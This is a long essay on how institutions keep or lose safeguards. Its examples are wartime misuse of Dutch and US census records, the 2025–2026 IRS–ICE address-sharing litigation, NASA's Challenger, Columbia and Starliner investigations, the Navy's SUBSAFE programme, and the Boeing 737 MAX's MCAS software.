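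The effects of the register and the police depended on each other. From September 1942, about half the Jews in Amsterdam whom the Germans ordered to report for Westerbork stayed away, although they could be sent to a concentration camp for it. The police then had to fetch them from home, using addresses from the register. The addresses were useful only if someone was prepared to make the arrests, so the same register could be deadlier in one district than another. The Anne Frank House writes that Lentz's perfectionism led to the deaths of many of his compatriots. This is very probably true, but nobody has shown how many, and the register does not by itself account for the difference between 73 percent and 40 percent.

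### The American census

The United States was never occupied. In 1940, its law allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics and barred anyone from using them to the "detriment" of the person who gave them. The census that year recorded each person's race.

Two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Census Bureau issued the first of several reports on where people of Japanese ancestry lived. It gave the army figures for small districts in January and later provided maps showing how many lived on each city block. At the end of February, it sent one of its senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans and Japanese immigrants. The government sent about 120,000 of them from the West Coast to camps.

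None of the maps named anyone. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission that investigated the internment, Okamura argued that the bureau had still broken the law, since imprisonment was plainly to people's detriment. Vincent Barabba, the bureau's director when Okamura made the statement, had told him that the detriment clause did not cover totals from which nobody could identify an individual. No court had settled the point.

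In March 1942, Congress removed any doubt about whether the bureau could share names. The Second War Powers Act allowed the Secretary of Commerce, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", to give any census record to any government agency whose head requested it in writing for use in the war. Barabba wrote that the clause passed with little debate. The Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* reports that the bureau had lobbied for the act. J. C. Capt, the bureau's wartime director, had been willing to let defence officials check confidential records even before the law changed. Congress suspended the confidentiality rule for the duration of the emergency, whereas Madison's parchment barriers failed because nobody enforced them.

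On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, DC, area. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, was investigating a threat against President Franklin Roosevelt. Scientific American's *Confirmed* recounts that the Census Bureau supplied the information within seven days. The list had 79 names and, according to the Honolulu Advertiser, also gave each person's address, age, sex, citizenship and occupation. The alleged threat was a remark a man had made 17 months earlier on a train to an internment camp. By the time of the request, he was in hospital with schizophrenia.

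For decades the bureau denied that it had disclosed names. From the 1960 census onwards, its publicity claimed that it had refused to give the War Department the names of Japanese Americans, and offered this as proof that people could trust it. In 1980 Barabba conceded that "a different account would be appropriate in the future", but said there was no evidence that the bureau had released names. In 2000 another director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for the neighbourhood figures. Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that no definitive evidence of named disclosures had emerged. They found such evidence a few years later and published it in 2007. The bureau had kept no record of the exchange, so they searched the files of its parent department, where copies of the request and the replies had survived. Prewitt called the evidence convincing.

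Seltzer thinks a reply within seven days points to a well-established routine. That suspicion is reasonable, but the files contain no similar request for Japanese Americans in other areas, and it is unclear whether the Secret Service ever watched anyone on the list. The list also came too late to affect the removals from the West Coast, which were about 80 percent complete by July 1942. As far as anyone has shown, the names did much less harm than the block maps, which the bureau thought it could release without a new law. A safeguard that protected only names would have left the army with its most useful census material.

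The bureau had also broken the promise of confidentiality in 1918, when it gave the Justice Department and the draft authorities information about several hundred young men for use in prosecuting draft evaders. Confidentiality returned in 1947, and the present law is stricter, but Congress could vote to suspend it again.

### Records that a new government cannot misuse

A law cannot protect records from a government that can change the law. Limits on what the records contain or on who is able to read them can survive such a change. The simplest limit is data minimisation, collecting and keeping no more personal information than a task requires. After the war the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. A French law of 1978 prohibited storing details of people's racial origins, religion or political opinions in computers.

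Leaving race out of the 1940 census would probably have worked in the American case. The bureau could not have made its block maps, and it would have had to guess from surnames and birthplaces who belonged on Morgenthau's list. Leaving religion out of the Dutch register would have achieved less. The Germans ordered people to report any Jewish grandparents, and nearly everyone did, so the occupiers collected the information they needed within a few months without relying on the religion recorded in the old register.

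A government that does not record ethnicity cannot easily tell whether its schools or hospitals treat one group worse than another. Seltzer and Anderson note that advocates for some vulnerable minorities in the United States and Britain have been among the strongest supporters of asking about ethnicity, because programmes to redress discrimination depend on the answers. Nobody can know in advance which facts will become dangerous, since persecutors have also singled out people who lived in cities or could read.

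Statisticians can sometimes learn the size of a group without learning who belongs to it. A survey of one household in twenty measures the size of a minority fairly well but records the names of few of its members. Another method, randomised response, hides even those. Each person secretly tosses a coin before answering whether they belong to the minority. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. If 2 percent of people belong to the minority, about 26 percent will answer yes, of whom 25 points come from the second toss. The statistician subtracts those 25 and doubles the remaining 1 to get 2 percent. Someone who steals the forms learns very little, because only about 6 percent of those who answered yes are in the minority. However, the survey in this example needs about 40 times as many people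 to be as accurate as a direct question, so it is useless for a small town. Nor can a school use this method to find the children who need lessons in another language.

Deletion suits a census better than a register, which has to keep current names and addresses for pensions and polling cards. The bureau could answer Morgenthau in 1943 because it still had the names from 1940. If it had destroyed them after the count, it would have had nothing to hand over, although historians and people tracing their families would have lost a great deal. Deletion works only if it reaches every copy. In 1946 the Dutch government called in the register cards marked with a J and destroyed them, but many town halls still had their copies of the wartime lists. Croes and Tammes could do their research only because the destruction was incomplete.

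Another approach is to split the records so that no single body has enough to identify anyone. Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept its answers in one file and people's identities in another. A third file linked the two, and the researchers stored it abroad, beyond the reach of their own country's courts. Okamura proposed moving identifiable census records to the custody of the federal courts, because the president commands the Census Bureau but not the judges. Splitting records makes research slower and legitimate corrections harder. It also gives no protection against someone who controls all the holders. The Dutch municipalities each kept their own register, but the German occupiers had power over all of them, and in 1941 the German police ordered them, province by province, to hand over lists.

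Encryption can do the same job without moving the files. It scrambles a record so that nobody can read it without a key, which can be held by someone other than whoever stores the record, or divided between custodians. For example, if the key is the digit 7, a computer can give one custodian a random digit, say 4, and give the other 3, so that the two add up to 7. Only the last digit of the sum counts, so a 4 could belong to any of the ten possible keys, and neither custodian learns anything from one share alone. Real keys are far longer, and more elaborate schemes let any three of five custodians rebuild the key, so that the archive can still be read if one share is lost.

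Splitting the decryption key among several custodians would suit old census returns, which officials seldom need to read, but it is a poor fit for a working register. A clerk who routinely looks up addresses needs a way to unlock them, so anyone who can give the clerk orders can get them too. A government can also order the custodians to produce their shares of the key, unless one of them is abroad or is the person the record describes. If custodians withhold or lose their shares, nobody can misuse the register, but the public also loses the service it provides. The practical protection for a live register is mostly to leave out data the service can do without and to prevent links to other databases, though this would not have hidden a Dutch family's address in 1942.

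### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Tax offices need people's addresses, and a current American dispute is about who else may have them. After the Watergate scandal exposed political misuse of tax files under President Nixon, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. For some criminal investigations outside tax law, an agency may ask for a taxpayer's details. The request must be in writing and, according to Parker Tax Pro Library, must include the person's name and address, the crime in question and the specific reason the information is relevant.

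In 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a deal that led the IRS's acting head to resign. That summer ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people whom it suspected of being in the country unlawfully, and the IRS sent back 47,289 records. Such requests must include the person's address, a rule that makes it harder for an agency to use tax files to search for people in bulk. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (2026) reports that the IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode. MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that some entries read "unknown address" and that ICE named the same contact person for every case.

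A federal judge in Washington stopped the sharing in November 2025. *CTR v IRS Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) found that the IRS had disclosed addresses unlawfully and had not explained why it was abandoning its policy of strict confidentiality. In February 2026, after the IRS admitted errors, the judge said the agency had broken the law about 42,000 times (Farrell, 2026, *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*). A court in Massachusetts also blocked the sharing that month.

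But in a separate case the same month, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the IRS from sharing information with ICE (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The court held that the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request. The judges expressly gave no opinion on whether the agreement was legal, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*.

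On 8 September 2026 a different panel of that court upheld the November order. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes its finding that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code. The two rulings can be reconciled because the February panel said that the IRS may answer valid requests, and the September panel said that these requests were not valid. The IRS can still share an address if ICE meets the conditions. The administration complained that the order hampered law enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, said it would keep using every legal tool to find and deport people with final removal orders. On 7 October judges at the appeals court that covers Massachusetts heard arguments on the same exception. According to Manganis (2026), in *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, they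 repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it seek almost anyone's returns.

The legal question resembles the one in the American census case, though deporting people under immigration law is not comparable to the Holocaust. People gave the government information for one purpose, and officials want it for another. This time Congress has not changed the law and independent judges have enforced it, so the confidentiality rule has had some practical effect. But ICE had the 47,289 records before any court acted, and the September panel accepted that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy". When the administration objected that the rules obstruct investigations, the judges answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Congress could resolve that complaint by changing the law, as it did in 1942.

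Voter records have had a further protection, because the states keep them and the federal government has to ask for them. The Justice Department has lost at least 23 lawsuits to make states hand over voter data, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). The department passed the data it did obtain to a branch of ICE, and in October 2026 a federal judge ruled the project illegal. State control of the rolls prevented a complete national list, but it did not protect voters in the states that had already complied.

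## Challenger, Columbia and Starliner: lessons NASA recorded and lost

Judges could protect American tax files in 2025 because Congress had passed a law in response to Watergate. Two shuttle accidents at NASA, the American space agency, are a good test of whether remembering a disaster prevents the next one. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, and a presidential commission told NASA which of its own habits had contributed. In February 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts, after managers had again grown used to a visible fault.

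NASA's staff had good intentions. Rear Admiral Stephan Turcotte, who spent much of the Columbia investigation among the shuttle workforce, said "These are good people", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

### The seals on Challenger

A shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter for the crew, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. The rings were not supposed to erode, but on some flights they did. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers concluded after the first case that the joint could tolerate the damage, and NASA kept flying while they worked on a fix. Engineers came to treat later erosion as normal, and each slightly worse case widened the range of damage they considered acceptable.

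The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has yet followed it. She argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so following them more strictly would not have saved the crew. Vaughan later helped the Columbia board write its comparison of the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

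A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every launch had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 62 percent. If the risk were only 1 in 500, it would be about 95 percent. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th, so NASA could hardly have told from the first 24 which of these risks it faced.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad. Gas eroded the main O-ring in one joint and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed to know how cold affected the rings, but the tests had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return.

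On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C). Thirty-four people in three places discussed this by telephone for two and a half hours. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The engineers thought cold was dangerous but had no figures to prove it. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and voted to accept the risk, without giving the engineers a vote.

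The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, criticised NASA for making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe, when normally the contractor had to prove that it was safe. When nobody has good data, whoever has to prove their case loses, so this reversal was enough to decide the argument.

### What NASA changed after 1986

The Rogers Commission recommended redesigning the joint and limiting flights to the number NASA's resources could support. It also recommended a new safety office, independent of the programmes it checked, whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The office would have direct authority over safety throughout the agency and enough staff to exercise it.

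NASA learned from that particular fault. It spent 32 months redesigning and testing the joint before flying again, and no booster joint destroyed another shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought Challenger had also led managers to watch the boosters and engines closely and pay less attention to foam. Madison had similarly complained that the men who drafted the first state constitutions guarded against one danger and neglected another.

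NASA created the safety office in July 1986 but did not give its head direct authority, and safety staff at the field centres were still funded by the programmes they oversaw. In 1990 Congress's audit office concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation and recommended funding it centrally, which NASA never did. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, each programme bought safety services from its centre, so the amount of checking depended on that programme's budget. Virginia's judges had similarly depended on the legislature for their pay.

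NASA later reversed other improvements. In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. A 1996 contract gave most of the work to one company, United Space Alliance, and NASA moved from "oversight" of contractors to lighter checks it called "insight". It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held safety posts for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was supposed to independently assess his own work.

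In 2002 a task force proposed that each shuttle launch require three approvals, or "keys", one of them held by an independent safety body that could therefore stop any flight. NASA had no similar arrangement when Columbia took off.

Reviewers told NASA in 1990, 1999 and 2002 that its safety staff were not independent enough, so NASA had not simply forgotten the lesson. But the reviewers had no power to make NASA act on their advice, which remained only a written recommendation.

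### How foam became a maintenance problem

Foam insulated the external tank, which held liquid hydrogen at minus 423°F (minus 253°C), to keep ice from forming on the outside and breaking off during launch. NASA required in writing that the tank shed no debris, because the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet debris damaged Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble approving the flight if they had known this would happen.

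The shuttle came home safely, and foam kept falling. Of the 79 flights with usable photographs, 65 showed some foam loss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that orbiters returned with an average of 143 pits in their tiles. Managers gradually came to treat foam as a repair job between flights rather than a danger. They called new strikes "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen similar ones before and believed it understood them.

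The largest pieces of foam came from a ramp, shaped by hand, near the struts that attached the orbiter to the tank. After the first known loss from this ramp, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case without addressing why the foam had come off. Five years later, debris from a booster damaged the shuttle Atlantis so badly that its commander compared the result to a shotgun blast. The debris knocked off one tile, and a thick aluminium plate that happened to lie underneath may have stopped the heat from burning through. The crew inspected the damage with a camera the day after launch, but NASA did not make such inspections routine.

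In October 2002, foam from a ramp on the shuttle's external tank struck a booster. NASA had given every earlier ramp loss it knew about a formal classification that required an answer before the next launch, and its photo analysts recommended the same classification this time. Managers chose a lower one and eventually let two flights launch before the answer was due. At the review for the first of these flights, the tank's managers argued that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramp would not shed foam. The Columbia accident board later calculated that the ramp had shed foam on about 10 percent of flights.

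The second of those two flights, Columbia, lifted off on 16 January 2003 and lost foam from the same ramp. It was the seventh such loss that investigators could find. The first six had destroyed nothing, but if each had carried a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, NASA would still have had a 40 percent chance of getting through all six.

### Three requests for pictures

Foam hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the next morning. No camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, one was out of focus and one showed only the top of the wing. The analysts' chairman, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, to see if the military could photograph Columbia in orbit, the first such request. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reproduces part of the board's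 account, records that by that afternoon, before any analysis had begun, managers had decided there was no safety problem.

Boeing engineers worked through the holiday weekend to estimate the damage, using a computer model called Crater that had been tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. The model predicted a hole deeper than the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small debris. That Sunday, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, asked by email whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he never got an answer.

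The second request for pictures came on Tuesday 21 January, when a manager at United Space Alliance passed on his engineers' wish for them to Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle integration at NASA. Austin telephoned the Defense Department to ask what it would take to get them. The third request came that afternoon from the team analysing the strike. All its members wanted pictures, and Rocha emailed to ask if they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He sent the email through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, so managers took it for a technical preference instead of an urgent need.

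Hale called a military contact the next morning, and the armed forces began to plan. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge during the flight. Ham asked several colleagues if they had a "requirement" for pictures, and each said no. She did not ask the team studying the damage. NASA's liaison officer cancelled the request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of Hale's call. The board concluded that Ham had ended the requests, though before it reported, sources had told Spaceflight Now that lower-level managers were mainly responsible.

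Ham worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt its experiments. According to notes the board obtained, she also said that nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. Managers had not studied whether that was true. The board later described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. But its chairman, Harold Gehman, had earlier told Congress it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome, as Furniss reported for Flight International.

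Managers then told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images, without explaining how. The engineers needed the images to show how serious the damage was. As at Thiokol, they had to prove that something was unsafe. When they presented their analysis, they left out a slide about the need for images, and a manager who summarised their work for Ham's team omitted most of the uncertainties. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke apart over Texas.

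Some of the missing protection already existed in writing. According to a NASA case study (2011), standing procedures should have made the analysts a "Tiger Team" with defined powers and duties, but they never received that status. The conduct of NASA's most senior safety official, Bryan O'Connor, is more troubling for the case for separate safety offices. Although he held a high post outside the programme, he deferred to the shuttle managers when he heard about the possible request for pictures, and did not challenge the programme's view of the danger.

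### The independent technical authority

The board's main structural recommendation was an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements. Unlike a safety adviser, who can only object when a manager waives a rule, the authority would decide every waiver request. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Because falling foam violated a written requirement, the shuttle's managers would have had to ask the authority for a waiver instead of settling the matter among themselves.

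NASA first placed such an authority under its chief engineer. From 2006 it divided the role among senior staff at its field centres, and its rules now provide for engineering, safety and medical authorities funded separately from individual projects. This is an improvement on 1986, though the authorities still work within the agency whose projects they judge. BTW Media reports that an outside task group found NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations the board wanted completed before the next launch. On that flight, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying again to redesign it.

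The shuttle completed 22 flights after Columbia without another loss. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a 68 percent chance of this happening even if the risk had not changed, so the record is weak evidence that the new authority made flights safer. A less ambitious change, having crews inspect the heat shield on every flight, may have mattered as much, because engineers no longer had to persuade a manager that pictures were necessary.

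### Starliner

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA paid two companies to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 Boeing received a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion for a capsule called Starliner, and SpaceX received one worth $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon. Starliner had thruster trouble on both of its uncrewed test flights. NASA accepted the risk, and on 5 June 2024 it launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on the first flight with a crew.

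Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and for a time the capsule could not move forward or fully control its direction. Controllers and crew recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. After a long dispute over whether Starliner could bring the astronauts home safely, NASA returned it empty in September 2024. The astronauts, who had expected to stay for one or two weeks, came back on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

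NASA appointed an independent team to investigate and published the team's report, partly redacted, on 19 February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) details the findings, which drew on 66 interviews. The team identified three organisational causes. NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to learn enough about the spacecraft, Boeing's poor systems engineering had left thrusters running outside their tested limits, and NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two working suppliers.

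Several findings about dissent over Starliner resemble those made after Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Some staff felt that NASA had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Strong personalities at NASA and Boeing presented the data so optimistically that some colleagues thought they were lobbying, and one person compared disagreeing with them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described shouting in meetings. Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut* adds that people outside Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme felt particularly excluded. Roberto (2026), who had studied how NASA's leaders played down ambiguous threats on an earlier mission, thought many of the same problems had returned.

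The launch schedule also increased the pressure. The launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch. Staff who always expect to launch soon have little chance to reopen a basic question such as why the thrusters overheat.

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed his own agency as well as Boeing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes him as saying that NASA lacked the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence and had applied "insight versus oversight" inconsistently. NASA had also replaced oversight with insight in the 1996 shuttle contract. The power to refuse certification is a weak safeguard if the manufacturer holds most of the information, a problem that also arose with Boeing's aircraft.

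The investigators made 61 recommendations, according to Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026). One was to class the flight as a Type A mishap, the category that includes the loss of Challenger and Columbia. NASA uses this label for damage of at least $2 million, the loss of a crewed craft or an unexpected loss of controlled flight. No one has to be hurt, and the category also included a research aircraft that had recently landed with its wheels up without injuring anyone. Starliner had briefly lost control, and Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the threshold, or $200 million. He said he was not equating the flight with the shuttle disasters.

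Calling the flight a mishap also put it into NASA's mishap database, where later engineers could find it. The agency's outside safety panel thought that declaring a mishap soon after Starliner docked would have made it clearer who should decide how the crew came home. During the flight, NASA had not classified it as a mishap or even as a close call. NASA had similarly downgraded the foam strike of October 2002. In both cases, it did not follow its procedure for serious problems because it had not labeled the problem as serious.

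Starliner also provides some evidence that remembering the earlier accidents helped. When Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced in August 2024 that the capsule would return empty, he cited the loss of two shuttles and the need for staff to speak up. The people who doubted Starliner eventually prevailed, unlike the doubters in 1986 and 2003. But they also had an alternative, because SpaceX could bring the astronauts home. The desire to keep two suppliers had encouraged NASA to take too much risk with Starliner, but having a second supplier also made it practical to be cautious.

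NASA (2026) said that it was correcting its mistakes, would hold leaders accountable, and would not fly another crew on Starliner until it had found and fixed the technical causes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators had still not found the root cause of the thruster failures. There was reason to be cautious about promises of reform, because NASA had announced after Starliner's first test flight in 2019 that a review had identified organisational problems at Boeing.

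### What the Navy did after Thresher

The US Navy submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint leaked and flooded the engine room. Two months later the Navy started SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and help them surface if it gets in. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had a SUBSAFE certificate. For a submarine to be certified, the shipyard must have documents proving that critical parts meet the requirements, and auditors check both the yard and the vessel.

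SUBSAFE divides power among three groups. Programme managers manage cost and schedule, a technical authority owns the requirements, and a separate organisation verifies compliance. A manager who wants to relax a requirement needs the other two groups to agree. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few exceptions and that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

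The Navy also did more to preserve the lessons of past accidents. It trained staff with the history of its lost submarines, whereas NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers or future managers. Since 1996, the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, and NASA's senior managers had recently attended the 143rd presentation of its seminar. The programme's head serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reason for every technical requirement so that their successors can check it before dropping the requirement.

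The Navy counts 16 submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has lost only one since, Scorpion in 1968, which did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. SUBSAFE is unlikely to deserve all the credit for this improvement. Many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats, and submarines would have become safer anyway as steel, welding and navigation improved. SUBSAFE also covers only flooding and recovery from it, a narrower range of problems than a spacecraft can have.

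The comparison with NASA is imperfect for other reasons. The Navy had dozens of submarines, many of the same design, while NASA never had more than four working orbiters and flew about five missions a year in total. The Navy therefore had far more chances to find and correct faults. It could also restrict an uncertified submarine to shallower depths, while shuttle missions had to reach orbit. Defence budgets protected the submarine force from much of the pressure that NASA faced after the Cold War.

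The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that independently checks US Air Force launches and has no stake in their cost or schedule. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for these launches, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The gap suggests that outside checks help, but some of it may have other causes because the two groups flew different mixes of rockets and payloads.

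### Budgets, risk and hindsight

Lack of money is a plausible rival explanation for the Columbia accident. NASA had promised a great deal despite a shrinking budget, and managers were working towards a February 2004 deadline for a major piece of the space station. Perhaps a richer agency could have managed with a weak safety office. But the cuts also reduced the safety staff, the inspections and the camera teams that filmed launches, a common-cause failure that weakened several safeguards at once. An independent authority is meant to withstand this kind of pressure, but it can do so only if its own budget is secure.

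Spaceflight may also be so dangerous that no organisation could have prevented every loss. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or 1.8 percent, which is lower than the failure rate of the Air Force launches that the board held up as an example. The board accepted that nobody running such a technology can avoid accidents indefinitely. It also warned that extra layers of protection make a system more complicated and can cause new failures. These are reasons not to expect perfection from an independent authority, but they don't explain why NASA flew with two faults that engineers had been discussing for years.

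The strongest defence of the managers is that hindsight makes the fatal warning look clearer than it was. NASA's list of the shuttle's most critical items had 4,222 entries, and every flight brought anomalies. If NASA had grounded the fleet for every unexplained one, the shuttle would never have flown. When the danger seemed obvious, as with faulty wiring, NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months. The board rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because people who play that game know they might die.

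This defence is stronger for the years in which NASA accepted foam strikes than for its refusal to obtain photographs. Rocha and his colleagues knew without hindsight that they lacked information, and they asked for it while the crew was still alive. Getting the photographs would have taken some time away from experiments. Even a small chance of saving seven people would have justified that delay, regardless of how the flight ended.

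Hindsight can also make a bad decision look good. Starliner landed safely in New Mexico in September 2024, although another thruster failed on the way down and left one axis of control without a backup. If Wilmore and Williams had been on board, they would probably have survived, and the managers who wanted them to fly home in it could have cited another successful flight.

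## The Boeing 737 MAX: software in place of redesign and training

The Boeing 737 MAX had software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS was a technological fix in Weinberg's sense, because it let Boeing avoid redesigning the plane and retraining pilots. Most of those pilots had never heard of it. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design as safe, relying heavily on checks by Boeing's own employees.

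### Larger engines on an old design

In 2011 Boeing was losing sales to a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The larger engines were hard to fit because the 737 sat low. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the low design to the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted bags by hand. On the previous version, the 737 NG, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing had to mount the larger ones further forward and higher up.

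The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding engine power at a high angle tended to raise the nose further. In a steep test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt its resistance decrease, although FAA rules required the resistance to change smoothly. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

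When pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. An earlier version, on a Boeing military tanker, compared readings from two.

### The value of avoiding a simulator

The FAA sorts the extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft into five levels. Level A can mean reading a bulletin, Level B can mean a computer course, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B to fly the MAX. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost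 Boeing $391 million or more on this contract. The FAA provisionally approved Level B in August 2016 and estimated that the course would take about two hours.

This goal influenced the design. In 2013, managers rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training. That year, employees also discussed how presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also moved the stabilizer. Boeing later replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but concluded that it had played the system down.

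### How MCAS grew

The first design moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was also pulling high g-forces. Test flights then showed that handling needed correction at low speeds too. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at a time and dropped the g-force condition. A false reading from one sensor could now trigger a large movement soon after take-off.

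Two senior managers approved the MCAS redesign on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers, later said he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

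Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign, even though the FAA's requirements depend on how serious a failure would be. If a failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that it is extremely improbable, roughly one in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. For a failure classed as "major", the limit is about one in 100,000. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false MCAS activation in normal flight within a few seconds, so it classed the failure as major and did not need a second sensor.

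Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six versions of an internal document but, as far as the committee could find, never told the FAA, which did not require Boeing to do so. Indonesian investigators later found the assumption incorrect, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

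### Company employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an aircraft, so American law lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers' employees, who check their company's designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. The FAA used to appoint the engineers who did this work individually and deal with them directly, but by the time of the MAX, Boeing selected them and they reported to its managers.

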